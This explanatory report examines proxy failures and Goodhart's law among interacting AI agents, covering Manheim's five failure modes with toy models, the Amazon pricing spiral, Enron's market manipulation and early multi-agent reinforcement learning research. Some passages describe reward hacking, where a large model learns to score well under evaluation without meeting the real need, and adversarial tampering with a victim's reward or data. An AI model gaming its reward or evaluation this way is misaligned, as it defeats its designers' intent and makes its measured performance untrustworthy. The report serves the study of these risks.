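# Proxy failures among interacting AI agents: what research covers, what it misses and what could help

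## What is a proxy failure, and what changes when several agents act at once?

A proxy failure happens when someone pursues a measurable stand-in for what they want, and pursuing it makes it a less reliable measure of what they want. For example, an education ministry wants children to learn (the goal) but cannot observe learning directly, so it judges schools by exam results (the proxy). Each school is an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. At first, scores and learning go together. Once budgets depend on scores, teachers drill pupils on exam questions, scores rise, and a high score becomes weaker evidence of what a child knows.

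The term "proxy failure" comes from *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023), which traces the same pattern through economics, neuroscience and ecology. The paper models the term on "market failure", and both terms cover partial divergence as well as complete breakdown. *Proxyeconomics* (Braganza, 2022) points out one reason proxies fall short of goals, which is that people have to build them with limited time and resources. A scientific journal's editors, for example, would like to know whether a study will replicate before they accept it, but nobody knows that yet.

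AI developers face the same problem as the ministry. They cannot directly optimise what they want from a large model, so they train it on a reward built from human ratings, labels from other AI models or automatic checks. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), high reward goes with real quality early in training, but a model can later learn to look good under evaluation without meeting the underlying need.

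That account involves one system and one proxy. But AI systems also share markets and networks, and their combined actions can cause a proxy to fail even if it would have worked for any one of them alone. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the existing literature on multi-agent AI did not address such failures. Whether that is true depends partly on which failures count.

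### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The general tendency is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote about monetary policy in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

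Neither sentence explains why the collapse happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. An earlier post by Garrabrant, *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), illustrates all of them with basketball and height:

- Regressional: selecting on the proxy also selects for whatever separates the proxy from the goal. Height helps in basketball, but the tallest person available is probably not the best player.
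- Extremal: very high values of the proxy occur in conditions unlike those in which anyone observed the original relationship. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: raising the proxy leaves the goal where it was, because the proxy did not cause the goal. A person who takes up basketball in order to grow taller will be disappointed.
- Adversarial: another agent, with aims of its own, exploits the choice of proxy. Aspiring professionals might lie about their height.

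The extremal mechanism has two versions. In one, the designer's model is too simple, like a straight line fitted to a curve that looks straight only over the observed range. In the other, the relationship itself changes beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low when the wind is stronger than their makers designed them for.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggest that the mechanisms tend to appear in roughly this order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. A designer who has dealt with noise may therefore still face worse problems. They find the extremal kind especially worrying because weak optimisation may give no sign of it.

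Adversarial failure, unlike the other kinds, requires a second party. In Hanoi in 1902, French officials paid residents for dead rats, and later for rat tails alone. As John and colleagues recount, rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, and some residents bred rats for the bounty. When the scheme ended, people released their now-worthless rats and the rat population surged. In this case, many people responded to one regulator's incentive. Manheim and Garrabrant concentrated on relationships of this kind and noted that there were further dynamics to explore.

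### How the shortfall grows with selection

The regressional mechanism is simple enough to work through with numbers. Let the proxy score M be the goal value G plus a random error X:

M = G + X

Suppose that the goal value G and the noise X are independent, average zero and follow the same bell-shaped distribution. On average, each then accounts for half of any given score, so a candidate who scores 4 has an expected goal value of 2, and one who scores 8 has an expected goal value of 4. The gap between the score and the expected goal value grows from 2 to 4, although nobody cheated and the noise distribution didn't change. With unequal variances, the expected goal value is the score multiplied by Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X)), so if the noise has three times the variance of the goal, a candidate who scores 8 has an expected goal value of only 2.

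Choosing the higher score is still right here, because 4 is better than 2. *Goodhart Taxonomy* therefore ranks this mechanism as the most benign of the four, though also the hardest to avoid. A selector who knows the distributions can discount each score to avoid disappointment, but doing so adds no information about who is best.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic* analyses the same sum with other distributions. If the error is heavy-tailed (extreme values stay fairly likely) and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, selection raises the expected goal value at first, but in the limit of strong selection that value falls back to what it would be without selection. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, extended the argument to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on a reward learned from people's judgements. Developers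 commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that this penalty does not solve the problem when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed.

A reader of the original post objected to treating proxy error as independent noise. A smiling face usually indicates a happy person, but it indicates nothing in a world full of smiling dummies, so the error depends entirely on which world one has steered into. The objection seems right, and one of the post's authors conceded that extremal failure is probably the more important kind. If the error is independent, hard selection can waste effort but cannot push the expected goal value below its starting average. Harm requires error that varies with the state of the world. Other agents are one obvious source of such error because they change that state for their own reasons.

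*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested how often optimising a proxy harder ends up lowering the true reward. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The researchers generated small artificial environments (grids, trees and random networks of states), gave each a true reward and proxies at varying distances from it, and then optimised the proxies harder and harder. Over some 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments.

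In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more pessimistic. They argue that the conditions for a harmless outcome are narrow, that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimisation. The experiment does not refute them, because its figure of a fifth of runs comes from toy worlds with random rewards and is not an estimate for a large language model. It is still evidence against assuming that every proxy turns harmful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the same reservation and adds that designers need to validate a proxy under the pressures it will guide. This is demanding for a group of agents, because testing each one separately does not test their combined pressure.

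### What a second learner adds

Even a single learner can change what it measures. A recommendation system changes what its users like, and so changes the data it learns from next. Maier and colleagues discuss this feedback but leave it out of their main argument because they consider the theory too preliminary. When there is a second learner, part of the first one's environment also changes as the second learns, a well-known problem in reinforcement learning. A strategy that worked against a competitor last month may fail this month because the competitor has changed, even though the rules and the physical setting are the same.

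Each agent then needs a model of the other as well as a model of the world they share. Manheim uses poker to illustrate the difficulty. Two-player Texas Hold'em has about 2.8 × 10¹² possible situations if only the cards are counted, and a third player raises that to 3.3 × 10¹⁵. Adding betting to the two-player game, even with a cap on the number of rounds, raises the count to the order of 10¹⁸. A bet also carries information about hidden cards, and it may be a bluff. A strong player has to work out what the opponent's bet means and what the opponent will conclude from the reply.

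No agent can represent all of that, so every agent simplifies. Manheim observes that many learning systems treat other agents as random noise or assume that none of them is hostile. Once an agent optimises hard against an approximate model of an opponent, that model can fail in the same ways as any other approximate model.

The outcome of each agent's choice also depends on what the others choose. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives an example with two self-driving cars, each picking a route for its passenger. A car alone on the motorway scores 6 points, and a car alone on the beach road scores 2. If both take the motorway, congestion reduces their scores to 3 each, and if both take the beach road, they each score 0. The motorway scores higher whatever the other car does (3 against 2, or 6 against 0). Both cars therefore take it and score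 6 in total, although they would have scored 8 by taking different routes.

The two-motorway outcome is an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Equilibria are stable but can be very bad. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even if every agent has exactly its owner's preferences and responds perfectly to the others, a game's only equilibrium can produce a loss almost as large as the difference between the best and worst imaginable results.

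### Three cases that look alike

A disappointing result involving several agents is not necessarily a proxy failure. The drilling school did have a bad proxy, and one school is enough to cause that problem. More schools would make the same problem bigger.

The prisoner's dilemma leads to a bad outcome without a proxy failure. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. The payoffs already measure exactly what each player wants, so a better metric would not help, but a binding agreement might, because it changes the game.

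Manheim and Garrabrant's example of siting windmills illustrates the remaining case if many builders replace their single regulator. Twenty developers share an accurate map of wind speeds, made before anyone built. They want electricity and use the mapped wind speed as their proxy. A developer who puts one turbine on the windiest ridge gets roughly the output that the map predicts. If all twenty build there, the turbines take wind from one another and the map is wrong for everybody. A trial with one turbine would not have revealed the problem, and no developer meant any harm.

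Manheim's definition describes failures of this last sort. A multi-agent optimisation failure occurs when an agent that can do well in some circumstances behaves in a way that damages its own outcome because of what one or more other agents do. Manheim specifies that either the agent's objective no longer matches the goal, or the relationship it has learned between actions, metric and goal has changed. Without this condition, the definition could include many plain conflicts of interest. Malice is possible but unnecessary (Manheim's five modes run from accidental steering to direct hacking), and the system as a whole need not break down. The definition counts only damage to the failing agent's own outcome, so sellers who profit when their pricing programs jointly overcharge customers have not failed in this sense.

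From here on, this report focuses mainly on proxies that fail only because several agents act on them. It uses two questions throughout to distinguish these failures from related ones. Would the failure remain if the agent were alone, and would it remain if the proxy were perfect?

| Case | If the agent were alone | If the proxy were perfect |
|---|---|---|
| A bad proxy with one agent | Remains | Disappears |
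| Accurate objectives that clash | Disappears | Remains |
| A proxy that fails only because several agents act on it | Disappears | Disappears |

A failure that survives both changes is usually one of competence, such as a car that cannot calculate the best route.

A trading program cannot be alone, since it needs someone to trade with, so the sensible comparison keeps the other traders behaving as they did when the designers checked the proxy. A "perfect" proxy tracks the goal of that agent's own designer or user in every state, including the states that other agents bring about. Giving every agent the welfare of the whole group as its objective is a different remedy, which would remove the prisoner's dilemma only by changing what the players want.

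Real cases will often combine a proxy failure with a clash of interests. If the twenty developers had a perfect forecast of output that accounted for everyone else's plans, most of them would spread out. Some might still take a site that costs a neighbour more than it earns them, and no forecast will remove that clash of interests.

A failure involving a group of agents doesn't always need a group-level explanation, either. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) treats reward hacking (scoring well by a route that defeats the purpose of the score) as a property of the evaluator rather than of the agents, and separately describes how aggressively the system searches for high scores. That is reasonable when many agents are scored by one flawed program, because a single persistent agent could find the same flaw. It fits the wind map less well, because the map was accurate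 for the first turbine and became inaccurate as the number of builders grew.

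## What kinds of failure did the first classification identify?

Manheim's classification contains five kinds of failure: accidental steering, coordination failure, adversarial optimisation, input spoofing and filtering, and goal co-option. The first two can happen without a hostile agent, while the other three involve an opponent exploiting a victim. Manheim traces all five to each agent acting on a model of the world that does not fully account for what the other agents do.

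Manheim first posted the list on the discussion forum LessWrong in 2018, with mostly human examples and a request for help in formalising them. Manheim wanted the categories to cover everything without overlapping, but was unsure of having achieved either. The 2019 journal paper adds toy models and calls the list "conceptually complete", within some stated limits. *Overoptimization Failures and Specification Gaming in Multi-agent Systems* (Manheim, 2018), an early version of the paper, described the failures as "not yet observed in practice", but the journal version describes them as already occurring, largely unnoticed.

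In the toy models, agent i pursues a metric Mᵢ instead of a goal Gᵢ. The agents optimise separately, without explicitly coordinating or knowing about one another in advance.

### Accidental steering

Accidental steering happens when several agents change a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate, and their combined effect triggers an ordinary single-agent failure. The proxy fails as it would if one agent had pushed the system too far, although no single agent did so and in some cases none could have.

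Suppose a metric starts at 0 and tracks the goal up to a value of 10, but any increase beyond that harms the goal. Three agents can each raise the metric by 4. One agent raises it to 4 and two together raise it to 8, which is safe, but all three together raise it to 12, which harms the goal.

A second model hides the danger better, because each agent sees only its own contribution. Agent i controls a quantity xᵢ, which is also its metric. All the agents share one goal, which depends on the total S of their quantities, a baseline a and a threshold T:

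Mᵢ = xᵢ

G = a + S if S ≤ T, and G = a − S if S > T

With ten agents and a threshold of 100, the results look like this:

| The other nine agents | This agent | Total | Goal, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 each | 9 | 90 | +90 |
| 9 each | 19 | 100 | +100 |
| 9 each | 20 | 101 | −101 |
| 11 each | 11 | 110 | −110 |

When all ten agents go from 9 to 11, every metric rises by 22% and the goal falls by 200. A cautious designer might miss this by testing one agent while the other nine stay at 9, because the goal then improves until that agent reaches 19. If ten designers each run that test and raise their agents to 19, the total is 190. When all ten agents rise together, the highest safe level is 10.

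Selfishness does not cause this failure, since all ten agents want the same thing. The failure also meets both tests for an interaction-driven proxy failure. It disappears if the other agents don't change their actions, and it also disappears if each agent can observe and pursue G itself. In that case, each agent would cut back if the total were above 100 and add more if it were below, so the only stable outcomes would be those with a total of exactly 100, the best result available.

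Manheim adds a reason to expect such accidents. Uncoordinated agents are likely to find it easier and more rewarding to work on factors that the others have left alone, which may also be the factors that their models describe worst. This is plausible, but Manheim does not test it. The nearest example is from academic science, where researchers under pressure to publish find new ways to loosen statistical standards, and their separate shortcuts together damage the reliability that they all depend on.

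Manheim's other example is overfishing. Fleets in several regions each watch their local stock, but their combined catch crosses a point at which the whole population collapses, and it recovers very slowly. A reader of Manheim's companion post, *Multi-Agent Overoptimization, and Embedded Agent World Models* (2018), objected that overfishing would happen even if everyone knew exactly what it would do. This is a good objection to the example, because a fleet that takes one more boatload keeps all of the profit and bears only part of the loss, so better information would not stop it. Manheim concedes in the paper that fishing groups are typically selfish. The objection doesn't apply to the threshold model, where an accurate reading of the total would be enough to prevent the failure. The same reader also accepted that the agents' ignorance of one another makes Manheim's setting different from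 the usual tragedy of the commons.

### The $23 million book

The best-known real case involves two pricing programs. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. The next day both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million.

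Eisen watched the page and worked out the rules. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. One round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

which is a rise of about 27% a day. At that rate a price doubles roughly every three days, and a $135 book passes $23 million in about seven weeks. The peak, $23,698,655.93, came on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. It did not stay there. On 23 April Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the price back up to $237.19.

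Each rule makes sense if the rival's price stays fixed. If the rival charges $100, profnath asks $99.83 to be the cheapest, and nothing more happens. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy to fill any order, so it had to charge more than profnath. It could hope to sell at the higher price because it had far more customer ratings. The spiral required only that the two factors multiply to more than 1. If bordeebook's markup had been 0.1%, the product would have been just under 1 and both prices would have drifted down.

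As Manheim says, the case shows that runaway dynamics can arise between very simple programs. It also fits the definition of accidental steering, because the problem would disappear if the rival's price were fixed, or if the pricing rule tracked expected profit, which is close to zero at $23 million. But it is a feedback loop, with no threshold and no large group of agents each adding a small push. The programs did not learn anything, and the damage was probably a few lost sales. It is also unclear how common such spirals are. Eisen thought it impossible that the laboratory had happened to find the only one, and Fortune (2020), drawing on pricing experts, listed competing programs among four likely reasons for absurd prices online, but neither gives a count.

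### Coordination failure

Manheim uses the term "coordination failure" for a clash between agents whose goals are potentially compatible. In the main toy model, agents with limited funds bid for shares of a fixed resource. Each agent receives a share in proportion to its bid and creates value by using its remaining money to exploit that share. Bidding only redistributes the resource, so all the money spent on it is lost to productive use.

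Manheim does not calculate how much the agents would waste. Economists have a standard model of a contest with the same sharing rule, and it gives an answer for selfish bidders. Let the prize be worth V, and let n identical bidders each choose a bid c. A bidder's payoff is

V × (own bid ÷ all bids) − own bid

Each bidder raises its bid until one more unit of spending brings in exactly one more unit of prize. When everyone does this, each bids V(n − 1)/n², and together they spend V(n − 1)/n. For a prize worth 100:

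| Bidders | Bid of each | Total spent | Net gain of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Two bidders together spend half the prize's value, and ten spend 90% of it. This spending is wasted for the group, because the shares would be the same if everyone bid a tenth as much. But a bidder that cuts its spending alone loses part of its share to the others.

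These bidders have accurate objectives that conflict, so their loss is not a proxy failure. By contrast, the goal of each of Manheim's agents is the total value that all of them produce, and in one version of the model their rewards are identical. If equally able agents understood this, none would have a reason to outbid another, because the total would be the same whoever held the resource. Each would bid the minimum, and almost nothing would be wasted.

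When agents with a shared goal overspend, the fault must lie in what they know or what they measure. They may not realise that the others share the goal, or each may use the size of its own share as a proxy for the group's output. That proxy is harmless for an agent with no competitors, but ten agents that all maximise their own share will behave like the ten selfish bidders and lose the same 90%. A better metric would help these agents but not the selfish bidders.

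Differences in ability complicate this. Suppose one agent turns each unit of the resource into 2 units of value and another turns it into 1. If they bid equally, they split the resource evenly and produce an average of 1.5 units of value per unit, whereas the abler agent alone would have produced 2. The weaker agent has set back its own goal by winning half. It would do better not to bid, if it knew it was the weaker one.

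Manheim's example is research funding. Many kinds of research benefit everybody, but scientists who want different projects compete for a fixed pool, and the effort they put into applications takes time away from science. Manheim suggests that the result is sometimes a net loss. Scientists also want grants for their own careers, so a real funding round probably combines an ordinary conflict of interests with the mistake in the model.

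The paper overstates the difficulty of coordination, which it says "can in general be considered impossible", citing Allan Gibbard's 1973 theorem on voting. Gibbard proved that almost any voting rule with three or more possible outcomes sometimes rewards voters for misreporting what they want. This is a serious obstacle to designing a rule for agents whose preferences differ, but it does not rule out coordination among agents that want the same thing, which is the case Manheim's model describes.

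### Adversarial optimisation

The three remaining modes involve an opponent. In adversarial optimisation, the victim has an incomplete model of how the opponent can influence the system, while the opponent understands the victim well enough to seek out situations the victim misjudges.

In one toy model, the victim sees a score equal to the true value plus measurement noise, and the amount of noise varies between options. Only the opponent knows which options are noisy. In the earlier regression example, tripling the variance of the noise halved the expected true value behind a score of 8. An opponent that can steer the victim towards the noisiest options could have the same effect without falsifying any scores.

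In a second model, the opponent exploits the victim's optimisation. The victim selects on M_V = G_V + X, where X is an irrelevant quirk of the metric. The opponent sees this and selects on the product M_O = G_O × X. If X averages zero and is independent of the opponent's goal, selecting on this product doesn't help the opponent by itself, because a high product goes with a high G_O when X is positive and a low G_O when X is negative. But the victim's selection favours options with high X, and among those a higher product goes with a higher G_O. Manheim calls the opponent's choice of metric "purely parasitic", since it works only because the victim is optimising.

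Manheim's everyday examples are a chess engine that learns which openings an opponent plays worst, and traders who buy or sell to start a price movement that other traders will follow. Manheim predicts that simple agents will generally lose to agents with more accurate models of them. Slower and older systems also stay exposed while new methods of exploitation keep appearing.

### Input spoofing, filtering and goal co-option

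An opponent can also manipulate the evidence a victim learns from. Spoofing adds false evidence, such as fake product reviews or market orders that the trader intends to cancel. Filtering removes true evidence. Suppose a seller has ten five-star reviews and ten one-star reviews, an average of 3. If the seller talks five of the unhappy customers out of posting, the average rises to about 3.7. Every published review is still honest, so checking each one for truth would not reveal the problem. Manheim points out that filtering may still be possible in systems where nobody can insert arbitrary false data.

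An opponent can also exploit a victim that chooses its own data by making misleading sources look especially informative, because the victim looks for the examples it expects to learn most from.

The Amazon case shows that an unguarded rule can both fail by accident and be exploited deliberately. Once Eisen's circle could predict two sellers' prices to the fifth significant digit, people began to think of ways to profit. Commenters on the post suggested that a buyer might get discounts from programs that copy quoted prices, which Manheim lists as a possible case of spoofing.

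Goal co-option, the last mode, occurs when the opponent controls the system the victim runs on or relies on. The opponent might change the victim's reward function, intercept its outputs, or alter the stored labels it learns from. Manheim notes that this can take much less effort than fooling the victim from outside. It can also be hard to spot, because a slight change to a reward function may have no obvious effect until the system is in use.

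Goal co-option has the weakest link to Goodhart's law. In the other four modes, a proxy stops working because of how agents optimise or what they observe. Here the proxy may have worked well until somebody replaced it, and the remedy is ordinary computer security. The LessWrong draft also classed exploiting quirks in a victim's goal function as goal co-option, but the journal paper moved this to adversarial optimisation.

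### Enron and the California power market

Manheim's historical example of an agent outwitting a regulator is the energy trader Enron. Some electricity markets set prices and production with an optimisation program whose criteria are public. An owner of power plants or lines can then schedule maintenance so that the program's results favour the owner. Manheim writes that such manipulation "occurred (legally)" in Enron's case. The official record is less favourable to Enron and describes somewhat different methods.

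California paid companies to relieve congestion on its power grid. According to the US Department of Justice's *Transcript of Deputy Attorney General Larry Thompson News Conference* (2002), prosecutors charged that Timothy Belden, who ran Enron's West Coast power trading, and others submitted false schedules that made parts of the grid look congested when they were not. Enron was then paid for relieving the congestion. The grid operator wanted power to flow freely and used schedules as its proxy for congestion, but the companies it paid were among those that wrote the schedules.

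Belden pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and told the court that the aim was to maximise profit for Enron, as CBS News reported in *Enron 'Mastermind' Pleads Guilty* (2002). A federal court later sentenced Belden and another former Enron employee, Jeffrey Richter, to two years' probation each, according to JURIST's *Ex-Enron executives sentenced to probation for electricity market manipulation* (2007).

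The word "legally" has some basis. In August 2002, the Los Angeles Times reported in *FERC Says Enron Exploited Loopholes* that federal regulators had found two Enron strategies that relied on false information and nine that only exploited gaps in the rules. But *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003), a report by staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), concluded that many of the strategies broke anti-gaming provisions in the market's approved terms. The report left physical withholding of generation, which would include strategic maintenance, to a separate inquiry.

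The staff report also contains good examples of adversarial optimisation and spoofing from the natural gas market, which fed into electricity prices. At Topock, a trading hub on the California border, Reliant drove up the price by buying and selling many times the gas it needed in quick bursts, and it sold near the top. FERC staff estimated that these trades added about $8.54 per million British thermal units to the price of gas in December 2000. The trades were real and broke no explicit rule in the certificate under which Reliant traded. Elsewhere, traders sent invented prices and volumes to the trade publications that compiled gas price indices, and five major companies admitted that their employees had done this. Buyers and regulators treated these indices as a measure of the market, while some of the firms that supplied the data stood to gain from moving them.

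Manipulation was only part of the cause of the California crisis. FERC staff named a supply shortage and flawed market design as the root causes, and judged that the attempts at manipulation would have failed without "underlying market dysfunction". The market performed well for its first two years, until cheap hydropower from the Pacific Northwest ran short. But prosecutors dated the conspiracy from 1997, well before the crisis, so the weakness was probably there from early on and became far more valuable to exploit when supply ran short. The case is evidence that the mechanism works on a large scale, but the traders were people, so it provides little evidence about how often AI agents will use it.

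### Are such failures unavoidable?

Manheim argues that multi-agent failures are in some senses unavoidable. An agent is part of the world it acts in, so its model of that world must fit inside the world, as Demski and Garrabrant stress, and must leave things out. Other agents are especially hard to simplify, because a full model of an opponent would include the opponent's model of the agent, and so on without end. Manheim cites a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, which holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, and infers that control will be imperfect if the system is more complex than the model. Optimisation adds to the problem, because the harder agents optimise a system, the more they change it and the less it resembles the conditions they learned from.

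*Multi-Agent Overoptimization, and Embedded Agent World Models* argues that game theory avoids the regress, by solving for every player's actions at once, only by assuming perfectly rational players who all know one another's objectives. A theorist can instead assign probabilities to a set of possible objectives, but somebody must choose those probabilities, and the opponent's real objective may not be in the set.

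Much of this seems right, but a simplification causes harm only if it leaves out something that affects the goal in the conditions that the agents actually reach. A thermostat has a far simpler structure than the room it heats, with its draughts, furniture and people, but it keeps the room comfortable because its model includes what matters for the task. In the threshold example, ten agents that know nothing about one another do no harm if each has a fixed limit of 10.

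Poker, Manheim's own example, is also a counterexample to the general claim that imperfect models must fail. Programs have beaten the best professionals at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, a game far too large to represent in full. One reason is that a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result against every possible opponent. A program that closely approximates this strategy does not need an accurate model of its opponent. The guarantee does not extend to games with three or more players, or to games in which the players' interests partly coincide. Those are the settings that concern Manheim most, so success at poker offers little reassurance about them.

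The paper moves between a weak claim, that the "prerequisites" for failure are always present in sufficiently complex systems of uncoordinated agents, and a strong one, that such failures will unquestionably continue to occur. The weak claim follows from the argument, but the strong one needs a further premise about how often imperfect models meet conditions that expose them. For example, if each of 500 independent deployments has a 1% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. Some deployment will then almost certainly fail, although any particular one will probably be fine. This reading also fits the paper's conclusion, which calls the failures "mitigable or avoidable if anticipated", though Manheim doubts that safety methods designed for single agents will be enough.

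In 2019 Manheim described the failures seen by then as minimally disruptive and attributed this to the simplicity of the agents in use. Manheim expected more sophisticated agents to trigger more problematic failures, and the problem to become harder to solve the longer designers put it off. A more capable agent reaches extreme conditions sooner, but it may also predict the other agents better. The toy models' formulas include neither effect, so they do not settle whether the forecast is right.

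### What the classification leaves out

Manheim acknowledges that the examples mostly involve two parties, or several agents that are each harmless, so they leave out groups that work together to manipulate a system and agents that manipulate others through intermediaries. Manheim adds that larger groups may produce kinds of failure that the list doesn't contain.

The list of five modes also leaves out factors that make a proxy failure worse. The paper's example is a system that predicts more crime in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. Police patrol there more and so find more crime, which seems to confirm the prediction. When several systems act at once, it becomes hard for any of them to identify its own effects.

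Manheim excludes failures that do not come from overoptimising a metric, such as bias learned from training data or a designer's neglect of fairness. Manheim also briefly mentions that payments between agents can create or magnify any of the five modes.

The reader who raised the fishing objection also asked how much of the list was new. To this reader, coordination failures looked like large prisoner's dilemmas. Adversarial optimisation looked like a special case of the principal-agent problem, the economist's term for the difficulty of getting someone to act on your behalf when their interests differ from yours. Spoofing and co-option looked like special cases of adversarial optimisation, with links to existing work on the security of machine learning. Only accidental steering was unfamiliar, and the reader would not have been surprised to find earlier work on that too. Manheim agreed that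 there were many connections, and said that mapping them would be a large project of uncertain use. The overlap weakens Manheim's charge that the literature had neglected these failures, at least for those that other fields had studied under different names.

In 2025, Lewis Hammond and colleagues catalogued the risks of multi-agent AI and objected that not all of them can be explained as overoptimisation. The prisoner's dilemma can't, and neither can pricing programs that jointly overcharge customers. A classification of proxy failures need not include these cases, but a developer who checked a group of agents only against Manheim's five modes could approve a system that does a great deal of harm.

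## What did research on learning agents cover before language models?

Before developers built agents on language models, most research on groups of learning agents was multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn in a shared environment. In 2019 Manheim argued that this research failed to address the five failure modes, and discussed three papers as evidence. Manheim is partly right, because none of the three separates the reward from what the designer wanted. But Manheim misdescribes one of them and leaves out an older line of research that comes much closer to the problem.

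### The three papers behind the charge

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues studied social dilemmas, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if all do so. The prisoner's dilemma reduces this to a single choice between cooperating and defecting. In a sequential dilemma, agents must also learn the many small actions that cooperating or defecting requires.

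Researchers at the AI company DeepMind built two simple video games. In Gathering, two agents collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove its rival from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, so an agent's only reason to fire at its rival is to have the apples to itself. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples were scarce or where a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less often where apples were plentiful. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey and earn a bonus if both are nearby when it is caught. The wolves hunted together more when this bonus was larger.

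Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. The researchers think the larger networks helped agents learn whichever behaviour was harder, which was aiming at a moving rival in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack. This complicates Manheim's forecast that more sophisticated agents will cause worse failures, because the harder behaviour can be cooperation. However, the default networks had only two layers of 32 units, so the result is weak evidence about modern systems.

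Leibo and colleagues recorded how often agents fired as well as what they earned, but they did not give the designer a goal that the apple count might fail to capture. Gathering is usually a prisoner's dilemma that agents have to learn to play, and counting apples more accurately would not make the agents fire less.

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that lets each agent have its own reward, including one that conflicts with the others' rewards. The method uses the other agents' strategies during training, but in one experiment the agents learned approximate models of those strategies from observation and did just as well. Manheim misdescribes the paper as an example of work that trains agents together on a single goal and handles competition by programming in models of the other agents.

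Lowe and colleagues also tackled a problem close to Manheim's. An agent that trains against one competitor can learn a strategy that works only against that competitor. They gave each agent two or three strategies and picked one at random for each round of training, so that no agent could specialise against a single opponent. Agents trained this way did better than agents with a single strategy. This addresses overoptimisation against a particular opponent, but Lowe and colleagues still treat the reward as what the designer wants.

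The third paper, *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), treats changing conditions as an opportunity. Its example is a person alone at a Go board who wants to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to place stones all along the edge, and after that there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player turns this into a game that people have played for millennia. Each player's improvement creates a new problem for the other, and the paper calls the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum. The sequence may also repeat in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

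Manheim is right that this paper does not engage with research on AI safety. It does mention a proxy failure in passing, noting that reputation systems meant to support cooperation give agents a reason to falsely inflate their reputations. Otherwise, it focuses on how the failure of old solutions pushes agents to find new ones. The same process is a hazard for a designer whose proxy depended on the old conditions.

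### Changing environments and shared credit

Much of the field's effort went into its own technical problems. One is that a second learner changes the environment, which can make stored experiences outdated, and many reinforcement learning programs learn from such experiences repeatedly. In the earlier example of two self-driving cars, the experiences one car stored while the other took the beach road record the motorway as worth 6 points. The first car will keep learning from that figure after the other switches to the motorway and its value drops to 3.

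Lowe and colleagues dealt with this by giving each agent two parts. The actor chooses actions using only what the agent can observe. The critic estimates how good those actions are, and during training it also uses information about what the other agents did. A stored experience then records that the motorway was worth 6 when the other car took the beach road, which remains true even if the other car's behaviour changes. After training, the actors work without the critics.

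Another problem is credit assignment, or working out how much each agent contributed to a shared result. In one of Lowe and colleagues' tasks, a speaker knows which of three coloured landmarks is the target, and a listener has to go there. Both earn more reward the closer the listener gets. If the speaker names the right colour but the listener goes the wrong way, the speaker loses reward despite doing its job correctly. With conventional methods, the listener learned to ignore the speaker and go to the middle of the landmarks. The listener reached the target in 32% of trials with the best of those methods, compared with 84% with Lowe and colleagues' new method.

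Larger groups make this harder. Suppose N untrained agents each choose between two actions at random, and the group scores only if all of them choose the same one. Lowe and colleagues prove that the chance of a single trial moving learning in the right direction is proportional to 0.5ᴺ, which makes it 256 times smaller for ten agents than for two.

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) proposed a remedy called COMA. A shared critic estimates the group's result given the action an agent took, then subtracts the average estimate over all the actions that agent could have taken, with the other agents' actions held fixed. Each agent therefore gets credit only for the difference its own choice made. In small battles from the video game StarCraft, COMA learned faster and reached better final performance than other methods of the same type.

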